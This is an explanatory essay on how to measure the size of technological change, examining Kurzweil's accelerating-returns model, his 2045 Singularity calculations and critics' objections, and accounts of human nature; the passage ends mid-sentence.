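# How to measure the size of a transformative technological change: Kurzweil's framework, its critics and other criteria

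## What does it mean to say that a technological change is large?

The size of a technological change is how much it alters the world on a stated measure, such as the number of people a field can feed, life expectancy at birth, or the number of calculations a dollar buys. People who claim that a new technology will transform human life rarely specify which measure they mean.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, is the best-known writer who has tried to measure the size of technological change. His main book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), followed *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. He argues that technology improves at an accelerating pace because each generation of tools helps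 people build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and argues that the acceleration will bring a "Singularity" by 2045. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed".

### Size, speed, date and value

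Kurzweil's definition joins speed and depth in one sentence, but a technological change often has one without the other. Farming took thousands of years to spread, yet it changed almost everything about how people lived. A new phone app can reach a hundred million people in a few months and have no remaining effect a decade later.

The date of a change is also separate from its size. In a 2002 debate, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002), Kurzweil put the Singularity at around 2045. More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology), would say only that it would probably come between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess near the middle of the century. The two men expected changes of much the same size, and an error of fifty years in either man's date would not have shown whether he was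 wrong about the size.

A large change is not necessarily a good one. An essay in Kurzweil's online archive describes an early period when population exploded while nutrition and quality of life fell, at least at first. It also notes that the printing press gave Europe cheap Bibles and, a few centuries later, cheap copies of *Mein Kampf*. Kurzweil calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", although in *The Six Epochs* he also promises that people will be able to live as long as they want. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that writers use "singularity" both for one of the greatest threats to human existence and for humanity's most magnificent achievement, so two people can agree that it is coming and expect opposite outcomes.

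In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave separate answers on how large the change would be, when it would come, how fast it would happen and whether it would be good. A reader can accept any one of these answers and reject the rest. He called the change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, with a "Post-Human era" perhaps a month or two, or a day or two, after the triggering event. He thought it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities.

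### Linear, exponential and faster

Forecasters usually predict a change by extending a curve, so their forecasts depend heavily on the curve's shape. Suppose a computer scores 100 on a speed test in year 0 and 200 in year 2. Three very different curves fit those two scores.

| Year | Linear: gains 100 every two years | Exponential: doubles every two years | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
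|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 3.5 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |
| 20 | 1,100 | 102,400 | – |

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period, and exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor. The last column follows a thought experiment from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers (2010) uses in *The Singularity*. Computers as capable as people take over the design of computers. After two years they double their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

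Growth can also be faster than exponential and still stay finite at every date. In his exchange with More, Kurzweil said that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2000. He calls this double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The size of a technological change can be measured by how much it speeds up economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. By these estimates, farming cut the doubling time by a factor of about 246, and industry cut it by a further factor of about 144. Another change of similar size would cut it to about two weeks.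 These factors don't measure how many years each transition took, which is what people usually mean by the speed of a revolution.

Charts of these trends often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 51,200 to 102,400. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on this axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth forms a curve that gradually flattens. Growth that is faster than exponential still curves upward, so a logarithmic chart is the right one for detecting it.

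A logarithmic axis also removes the "knee of the curve", which Kurzweil emphasizes and defines as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. In 2005 he thought that information technology was just reaching it, but a steady exponential has no such point. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year chart with an ordinary axis looks nearly flat until about year 7, when the quantity is an eighth of its final value. On a twenty-year chart of the same quantity, the apparent bend moves to about year 17, and year 7 looks flat. Judging the size of a change by how steep it looks on an ordinary chart therefore depends partly on where the chart ends.

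### Inputs and outcomes

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with a parable. A man guards his lake against lily pads that double in number every few days. When they still cover less than 1 percent of the water, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He comes home a few weeks later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the lily pads by 128, which is enough to take them from just under 1 percent of the lake to all of it.

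The parable is about being caught out by exponential growth, but it also bears on how to measure change. The pads multiplied at the same rate throughout. For months their growth made no difference to the fish, and then it killed them. Someone counting pads would have dated the large change quite differently from someone counting live fish.

Every attempt to measure the size of a technological change faces a gap between inputs and outcomes. Input measures track technical performance, such as computations per dollar, while outcome measures track results in people's lives or in society, such as life expectancy or income per person. Forecasters like input measures partly because they are easier to record and their curves are smoother, but inputs can improve rapidly while outcomes barely change. As More pointed out to Kurzweil, businesses had used computers for decades before any effect on productivity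 became evident in the mid-1990s, when companies finally reorganised their work around the machines.

People who agree to measure a technological change by its outcomes can still disagree about its size, because outcome measures can move in opposite directions. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, expects AI to make goods and services so cheap that "GDP may go down" while people's quality of life rises a great deal. If he is right, an economist who judged the change by total output would record a slump and miss the improvement in people's lives.

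Eden lists some of the quantities that different authors have said are accelerating: intelligence, the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, economic growth, and the rate at which energy flows through a system relative to its mass. There is no standard way to convert a gain in one of these into an equivalent gain in another, and a thousandfold gain in one does not imply any gain in the others.

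### Judging in advance and in hindsight

It also matters when a change is judged. Before it arrives, people have to judge it mostly from inputs and analogies. Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, names several obstacles to assessing a revolution in its early stages. The long-term effects are unpredictable and depend partly on what people choose to do. Such revolutions also reshape culture and perhaps even human nature. This last obstacle is especially awkward, because the people who judge the change afterwards may no longer care about what the forecasters measured.

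Even in hindsight, when the outcomes are known, measuring the size of a technological change requires choosing what to count. The historian David Edgerton (2008) objects to histories of technology that consist of dates of invention, and asks instead what people were using. His example is the flight of the X-43A, an experimental unmanned aircraft, which looks like a leap forward on a timeline of inventions but mostly like 1950s technology in a history of the machines in use. The aircraft's key technology, a supersonic version of the ramjet engine, was decades old, and the bomber that carried it aloft dated from the 1950s.

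### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. The use of the word to describe history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. This implies an enormous change, but doesn't specify a date or a unit for measuring its size.

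In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to Chalmers, Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 article, and his 1993 paper and Kurzweil's 2005 book then spread it widely. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Kurzweil used the word more broadly, for a whole period of deep and rapid change in which people merge with their technology.

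In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these versions into three schools whose modest claims support each other but whose bold claims conflict. If Kurzweil is right that technology follows smooth curves that let a forecaster date its milestones, then Vinge was wrong that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable. If Good's feedback loop takes hold, progress should outpace those curves.

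The confusion makes claims about the singularity hard to test. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, later told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year, by which he chiefly meant that AI was speeding up science as a whole (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). In December Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders observes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and without one nobody can show that either of Altman's statements was wrong.

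### Max More's three meanings

In his exchange with Kurzweil, More distinguished three meanings of "singularity", each with different implications for how large the change would be.

One idea is a horizon of prediction, a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. This describes the forecaster's ignorance and implies no particular magnitude. A coin toss, for example, is unpredictable but trivial. A change that we cannot imagine need not be immense, though people tend to assume it must be, and anyone who takes the horizon strictly cannot consistently state the size of the change in advance. According to More, the horizon also need not sit at a fixed date, since it moves outward as people advance. In that case there may be no single event to measure.

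A large change can also mean a wide gap between machine and human intelligence. In the runaway AI scenario, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, machines reach human level, become superintelligent immediately afterwards, and leave humans with no guaranteed place. By Chalmers's rough measure, a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison needs a common scale of intelligence, which Chalmers assumes for simplicity while admitting that others might reject it. Even a vast gap would not determine what happens to people. In some of the happier versions of the scenario, the machines raise humans to their own level by transferring human minds into computers.

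More himself favoured a surge into a posthuman era, a historically brief transition after which people do not age, think far better than anyone does now, and can reshape their own bodies and emotions. This could happen in stages, with different people at different points, and he thought that very long lives would probably come before superintelligence. The surge is large but finite, and it is the only one of More's meanings that lists outcomes in human lives. Observers could therefore check each outcome separately, although More did not say how long a life would have to be to count as ageless.

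Kurzweil agreed that his own models implied "at least" a surge. He took the prediction horizon, or "wall", to require infinite change, and he and Moravec worked out that a small change in the equations separates it from a surge. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power available, and suppose that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. If *V* is proportional to *W*, growth is exponential. If *V* is proportional to the square of *W*, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In Kurzweil's version, d*W*/d*t* = *W*² + 1, which gives *W* = tan(*t*), and this becomes infinite as *t* approaches π/2. The difference between a very large change and an infinite one therefore depends on an assumption about how inventions combine, so a prediction of infinity reflects the choice of equations more than the likely future.

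### The contraceptive pill

American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. It hardly registers on the measures that dominate forecasts of technological change. It performs no calculations, and its sales have never been more than a tiny share of any country's GDP. Even its advantage as a contraceptive looks modest when measured by failure rates. In ordinary use, roughly 7 in 100 women on the pill become pregnant in a year, compared with roughly 13 in 100 who rely on condoms. Computer engineers would expect at least a twofold improvement like this every two years.

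But a woman could take the pill without her partner's cooperation, and could plan long training or a career with far more confidence that a pregnancy would not interrupt it. Anyone who ranks technologies by how much control they give people over their own lives has to put the pill near the top of the twentieth century's list. Birth statistics cannot settle how large a change it was. American births peaked in 1957, three years before the pill was approved, so the pill cannot be the only cause of the long fall that followed.

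## How does Kurzweil measure the size of the coming change?

Kurzweil measures the coming change in three ways. He counts years of technical progress and expects about 20,000 years' worth in one century. He compares the power of computers with that of human brains and expects machines a billion times more powerful than humanity. He also places the change on a scale of six epochs that begins with the first atoms, and ranks it with the first appearance of brains. The contraceptive pill would score very low on all three measures.

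### Twenty thousand years of progress

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil tracks the rate of "paradigm shift", a change of fundamental technical approach such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. He believes this rate doubles every decade. His unit of progress is the amount people achieve in one year at the pace of the year 2000. He estimates that people made only about 20 such years of progress in the twentieth century, because the pace was far slower for most of it, and expects about 20,000 in the twenty-first.

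Anyone can recalculate these totals knowing only that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate is 1 in the year 2000, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The total depends on which rate is used for each decade.

| Rate used for each decade | Twentieth century (years of progress) | Twenty-first century (years of progress) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate at its end | 20.0 | 20,460 | 1,024 |
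| The rate at its start | 10.0 | 10,230 | 1,024 |
| A continuously rising rate | 14.4 | 14,759 | 1,024 |

Kurzweil's figures match the top row, which applies the pace of each decade's last day to the whole decade. Counting continuously lowers his total of 20,000 years by more than a quarter. The ratio between the centuries is 1,024 in every row, because the pace doubles ten times in a century. The calculation rests entirely on this assumed doubling and uses no facts about any particular technology.

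One basis for the doubling is a chart that More and Kurzweil discussed in 2002, which shows how long each new technology took to reach a quarter of Americans. Radio took 31 years from 1897, and the World Wide Web took 7 years from 1991, so the adoption time halved about every 44 years. If the rate of progress doubled that often, the twenty-first century would contain about 240 years of progress, five times as much as the twentieth. Kurzweil gets a halving time of about nine years by using only the latest step, from the mobile phone to the Web, because he thinks the acceleration is itself accelerating. His factor of a thousand therefore depends heavily on one pair of inventions. People can also adopt products faster without inventing new kinds of product more often.

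Kurzweil's total for the twentieth century has also varied. In an earlier talk for the website Edge, he put it at 25 years. A steady doubling every decade cannot give more than 20, however far back it extends, so the higher figure implies that progress accelerated more slowly than that for at least part of the century.

The measure is at its most useful for correcting forecasts. In 1990 some biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant pace the job would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubles every year, it takes a little over 13, which is about how long the project took. Kurzweil made the same kind of correction when a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. He accepted the hundred years as an estimate at the current pace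 and converted it into 25 calendar years. (Continuous counting gives 30.)

Everyone could agree on what fraction of the genome had been sequenced because its total length was known. Technology as a whole has no known total, so nobody can inspect the world in 2050 and count how many years of progress at the pace of 2000 have gone by. The 20,000-year figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of what doubling implies than as a measurement.

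### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the doubling to continue because of the law of accelerating returns, and in his exchange with More he expressed the law as equations for computing. As before, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design better ones:

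*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Putting *aW* in place of *V* in the lower equation gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. Knowledge then grows in strict proportion to how much of it there already is, and the only curve that does this is an exponential:

*W* = *W*₀ exp(*abt*)

Here *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The doubling time is always 0.693/(*ab*), so the percentage growth rate never rises.

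Kurzweil's history of computing is faster than that, since he says the doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century. To explain the difference he adds money. Suppose that *N*, the amount people spend on computing, grows exponentially at a rate *g*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to *N* times *V*. Then:

d*W*/d*t* = *abN*₀ exp(*gt*) *W*

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*abN*₀/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)]

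One exponential now sits inside another, which makes this a double exponential. (The formula in the 2002 exchange contains a slip and gives only an exponential of *t*². Kurzweil's 2005 book has the correct form.)

With the extra assumption, the equation makes the percentage growth rate proportional to spending, so the doubling time should halve each time spending doubles. Kurzweil does not draw out this consequence. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that the computer industry of the 1940s consisted of a handful of projects and that its yearly revenue had since passed a trillion dollars. Spending must therefore have risen many thousandfold, yet by his account the doubling time only fell from about two years to one. The growth may still have been doubly exponential, but rising budgets cannot have caused it in the simple way the equation describes.

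Kurzweil also fitted a curve directly to twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. The twentieth-century part summarises data, and the rest is an extrapolation that assumes the doubling time will keep shortening.

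### Moravec's objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the basic equation was too pessimistic. In a 1999 email to Kurzweil, he argued that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Suppose one invention gets twice the computation out of the same number of logic gates, another fits twice as many gates into the same space, and a third is an algorithm that needs half as many steps. Together they make a computer eight times as powerful. If each invention is one unit of knowledge, computing power should rise exponentially with knowledge, so that *V* = exp(*W*).

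With constants left out, d*W*/d*t* = exp(*W*) gives *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* is negative and rises towards zero. Computing power doubles each time the remaining time halves, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, and becomes infinite when *t* reaches zero.

Moravec then found problems with his own argument. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge uses computing power. He and Kurzweil agreed that the true relationship lay between *V* = *aW* and *V* = exp(*W*). Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still lead to infinity, and placed it between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*².

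If *V* = *W*^*p*, growth reaches infinity at a finite date for every *p* greater than 1, even 1.01, but not when *p* is exactly 1, which gives *V* = *W*. With *p* at 1.01, a trillionfold rise in knowledge would increase the percentage growth rate by only about 30 percent, so historical data could hardly distinguish a curve that ends in infinity from one that never does. Kurzweil found infinite growth hard to imagine, so he assumed that the true equations stop just short of it.

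An ordinary exponential never becomes infinite in a finite time. It takes ln(*W*/*W*₀)/*ab* years to reach any finite level *W*, and this time keeps increasing as *W* rises.

An exponential has no knee either, because moving *s* years along the curve multiplies its height by exp(*abs*) and changes nothing else. Kurzweil saw a knee in 2005, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he writes that "the sharply steepening part" of the curve began in the early 2020s.

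A forecaster needs a threshold from outside an exponential curve to single out a date on it, such as the point when the lily pads cover the whole lake. Kurzweil uses the human brain as his threshold.

### A billion times all human intelligence

Kurzweil dates the Singularity by comparing computers with brains. On his website, he repeats the central claim of his 2005 book, that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He describes this as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability.

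*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by researchers at AI Impacts who study the long-term effects of AI, reconstructs the calculation behind the date. In 2002 Kurzweil estimated the power of one brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. For the 2005 calculation he used 10¹⁶, his estimate of what a computer would need to reproduce the functions of every brain region. For ten billion people, a generous rounding of the world's population, the total is 10²⁶ calculations per second.

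| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations per second added that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains, calculations per second | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Ratio of machines to brains | 1 | 1 billion |

The table uses the low end of his range for the early 2030s. Specialised chips and spare capacity on internet-linked computers could raise that year's new computing power to 10²⁹.

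The arithmetic is correct, and a great strength of the method is that the date hardly depends on how powerful a brain is. Kurzweil also gives a higher estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second, for a simulation that includes the details of every connection. That is a thousand times higher, or about ten doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, the date moves by only ten years. The size of the change is much more sensitive to the estimate, since the higher figure reduces the ratio in 2045 from a billion to a million.

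A small error in the growth rate has a similar effect. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing has to double about thirty times in thirteen years, or roughly once every five months. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises more slowly, reaching 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2049 and giving a ratio of about 24 million in 2045. The two versions differ by only four years in the date, but by a factor of forty in the size of the change in 2045.

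AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion. In a single year of the early 2030s, by Kurzweil's figures, the world will add as much computing power as all of humanity has. He says this will not be the Singularity because it will not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough, but he gives no test for what would be enough. AI Impacts suggests that a billionfold ratio might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. This reading is more defensible, but it doesn't explain why the disruption should come in 2045 rather than ten years earlier.

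AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with all living brains, when he should count all the computers in use. This makes little difference, because if output doubles every year, each year's machines have more computing power than all earlier ones combined, and the total is at most about twice that year's output.

Software is a more serious gap, because calculations per second are not the same thing as intelligence. Kurzweil accepts this, but expects scientists to work out how the brain does its job and copy the method. He argues that the task is manageable because the genome, which specifies the brain's initial design, compresses to only about 23 million bytes, and because the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year. He told More that programmers' productivity was also doubling, but only about every six years, compared with every year for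 hardware. AI Impacts replies that he never converts the progress in understanding brains into an estimate in years. He shows that the software is improving quickly, but not that it will be ready when the hardware is.

If the software arrives, Kurzweil can convert computing power into years of progress. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than people today and think a million times faster, and says they would produce a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so speed alone accounts for his figure. This step matters to his case because unaided people could not keep up with progress a thousand times faster than in 2000, and he expects machines to take over the work before human minds become the limit. The conversion assumes that progress is limited mainly by thinking, and that experiments, construction and public acceptance can all speed up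 to match.

### The six epochs

The third measure is a scale based on the kind of change. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe according to where information is stored and what processes it.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
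| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch uses the products of the one before to create the next. Chemistry made DNA possible, evolution working through DNA produced brains, and humans used their brains and thumbs to build technology. Kurzweil supports the idea of acceleration with charts of historical milestones and a comparison of brain growth with computer growth. The most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while in 2005 computer capacity was doubling roughly every year.

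In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would begin with the fifth epoch, when people merge with their machines, and would spread outward in the sixth. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he estimates an upper limit for the sixth epoch of about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, supported by the whole universe. That is 10⁶⁴ times his figure for humanity, an increase that would take only about 213 doublings.

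A new epoch begins when a new kind of thing starts to process information, which the calculations leave out. The first creatures with simple brains started an epoch even though they had almost no computing power. Building a billion fast calculators would not start one, despite adding a great deal of computing power. The epochs are therefore closer to what people mean when they say that a technology would change what human beings are.

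But the scale only ranks changes. It has no unit, so it can't show how much larger the step into the fifth epoch would be than the step into the fourth. It also puts everything from the first stone tools to the smartphone in a single epoch. Farming, writing and the Industrial Revolution therefore don't count as steps, and the merger of people and machines outranks every event in recorded history before anyone has examined its effects. That ranking follows from dividing history by how information is processed. A historian who divided it by how people get their food, or by how long they live, would put the breaks elsewhere.

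### What Kurzweil has kept and changed since 2005

In 2024 Kurzweil kept the date of 2045, the six epochs and the law of accelerating returns. He repeated that growth would never become infinite, and called "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review in The New Republic, called the idea "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

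Kurzweil has narrowed the law. In 2005 he presented it as a property of evolution in general, both biological and technological. In 2024 he stated it as a law about information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version is easier to defend, but it gives much less support to the claim of 20,000 years of progress, which was about technology as a whole.

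The growth rate has fallen too. Kurzweil now writes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 16 months. In 2005 he said it doubled about every year. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, while his fitted curve implied about 220,000 times as much. He describes the record since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means ordinary rather than double exponential growth. *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates covering 2022 to 2025, quotes him as saying that the computing a dollar buys has risen 75 quadrillion times since 1939, which works out at one doubling about every 18 months.

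At the slower rate of one doubling every 16 months, the thirty doublings that the 2045 calculation places between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would take forty years, so the billionfold ratio would not arrive until the early 2070s. Higher spending could not make up the difference, because reaching the ratio by the mid-2040s would require about a million times the trillion dollars a year that Kurzweil assumed. Better software might do more. In the same remarks, Kurzweil says that the real gain is hardware multiplied by software, which he puts at millions of quadrillions in some cases. Counting software makes the measure more realistic but harder to check, because an algorithm can be a million times more efficient at one task and no better at another.

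Kurzweil has also changed what he expects to multiply. In 2005, his billionfold figure compared the intelligence of one year's new machines with that of all living human brains. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their own effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he said "many millions fold", and his 2024 book uses almost the same words. An increase of several million times could be hundreds of times smaller than a billionfold one, yet he still dates the singularity to 2045. If the ratio determined the date, a smaller ratio would have made the date earlier.

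Kurzweil has also changed his account of the epochs. He now writes that AI will bring humanity into the fifth epoch by passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He expects this by 2029, and a Cato Institute review from autumn 2025 reports the same timing. But he still defines the fifth epoch as the direct merger of human thought with digital technology, through brain-computer connections that he expects in the 2030s. A machine could pass the Turing test without being connected to anyone's brain, so passing it would not start the fifth epoch by his own definition.

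## Is giving people more power different from changing human nature?

Kurzweil's epochs place the merger of people and machines above every invention in recorded history. That ranking makes sense only if changing what people are counts for more than adding to what they can do. The empowerment criterion measures a technological change by how much it adds to what people can do or to how well they live. The human-nature criterion measures how far it alters what people are, such as how long they live and how their minds and bodies work. A tractor adds a lot to what people can do without altering what they are, so it scores well only on the empowerment criterion.

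Kurzweil can be read as saying that science has so far given people power and that the Singularity will change their nature, though he doesn't draw this distinction in *The Six Epochs* or in his debate with More. He comes close in the debate, where he says that the day a machine passes the Turing test won't be the Singularity, because that event won't "immediately alter human identity" profoundly enough. A machine that converses like a person would add a great deal to human power, so he must require something besides power before he calls an event the Singularity.

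Elsewhere Kurzweil combines the two criteria. When he calls the event of 2045 a transformation in human capability, he is using the empowerment criterion. But his essay *Reinventing humanity* lists a "quantum leap in evolution" alongside an end to illness, hunger, poverty and pollution. Faruque (2026), in *Immortality through AI?*, describes a passage in Kurzweil's 2024 book that connects the criteria more closely. Kurzweil lists ways people have gained control over themselves, including medicine, cosmetics, mood-altering drugs, books, apps that build self-discipline, and treatments that help transgender people change their bodies. He presents merging with superintelligent AI as the next step, one that will give people complete control over who they become. On this account, changing human nature is the most advanced kind of empowerment, because it gives people the power to remake themselves.

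### Kurzweil's definition of a human being

*The Six Epochs* describes the world after the Singularity as "still human", although it will have transcended its biological roots. Kurzweil can say both because he defines humans as the species that "inherently seeks to extend" what its bodies and minds can do. The idea dates back at least to 1486, when the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he had no ready-made form and must shape himself. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley explained his word "transhumanism" as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

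Kurzweil considers the drive to extend our reach the one unequivocally human quality. On this definition, no enhancement could change human nature, because every enhancement extends somebody's reach. Human nature would change only if people stopped trying to extend their reach. If everyone agreed in 2060 that 150 years was long enough to live and closed the laboratories, they would lose that drive without altering a single gene. The definition cannot rank changes by size, because antibiotics and a mind running on a computer would both score zero.

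Later in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil broadens the definition of being human from belonging to a species to belonging to a civilisation that seeks to extend its boundaries. This lets him conclude that future machines will be human, because a machine can belong to a civilisation even though it can't belong to *Homo sapiens*. He could hardly keep the narrower definition, since he says that "species" is a biological concept and that people are leaving biology behind.

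He then challenges anyone who disagrees to say where humanity ends. He asks whether a person is still human with a bionic heart, one neurological implant, two implants, ten nanobots (microscopic robots) in the brain, or 500 million, and whether it would make sense to put the boundary at 650 million. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that nothing changes along the way. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are still much balder than others. Measuring the size of a change requires only differences of degree, so the argument doesn't refute the human-nature criterion.

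Kurzweil sometimes writes as though human nature will change. In the same book he says that people are "upending biological evolution altogether". He calls opposition to any change in what it means to be human "fundamentalist humanism", and his examples of such a change are altering human genes and radically extending life. He thereby concedes that technology can change what it means to be human, which his definition rules out. In an interview with the American Foundation for the Blind, he complained that these opponents define humans by their limitations. He expects them to lose because people will find treatments for disease, suffering and short lives irresistible, even if the treatments change what people are.

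Kurzweil's vocabulary also shifted during the debate with More. He first predicted a "posthumanist period", in which machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of unenhanced people. Later in the conversation he asked for "post biological" instead of "post human". He worried that talk of a "remaining human future" would suggest that something profound was about to disappear, an impression he thought fed much of the opposition to the new technologies. He said the far side of the Singularity may properly count as human, but then added, "At least that is what we need to strive for," which implies that the definition doesn't guarantee a human future.

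Kurzweil also uses "human" as a term of praise. He calls much present-day thought petty and derivative, and treats the best work of Einstein and Beethoven as a rare glimpse of what people could be. He expects future minds to think at that level far more often, and so to be more humanlike than people are today. By this standard, the Singularity would change people enormously by making them more human.

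A critic writing in The New York Review of Books asks what such an ideal could rest on. People can reach beyond their limitations in many directions, and a definition that requires only that they do so doesn't favour any of them. Nietzsche, whom Kurzweil quotes with approval, thought that a morality of compassion held human development back. Kurzweil can't reply that sympathy is natural to our species, because he has rejected the species as a standard. He could answer that respect for the consciousness of others must survive, as he says elsewhere, but this is a moral principle he adds to his definition of a human being, and someone could meet the definition without it.

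### Other accounts of human nature

The human-nature criterion needs a definition of human nature under which some technologies could alter it more than others. One option is to define it by the traits typical of the species. *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of humans that arise from genes rather than from the environment. *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), by the philosopher Edouard Machery, similarly defines it as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of their species' evolution. An observer could then ask how many of these traits a technology shifts, and how far compared with the ordinary variation between people.

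Fukuyama's restriction to genes excludes trivial changes. Dutch men are about 20 centimetres taller than they were in the mid-nineteenth century, mostly because of better food and health, and few people would say that their nature has changed. But the restriction also excludes changes that almost everyone would want to include. If all adults took a daily pill that let them live to 200, their genes could stay the same, and so could human nature by Fukuyama's definition. Without the restriction, both the pill's effect and the increase in Dutch men's height would count as changes in human nature.

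An older option is to look for an essence, something that all humans have and nothing else does. Aristotle's candidate was reason. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that evolution makes such traits unlikely, because members of a species vary and a trait they all share today may not be universal later. An essence is also a poor measure of the size of a change, because a being either has it or lacks it. Kurzweil's candidate, the urge to extend one's reach, is an essence of this sort. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books observes that someone who expects human life to change so deeply might have been expected to deny that humans have an essence.

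The most usable option looks at the range of what people are capable of. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom picks out three general capacities:

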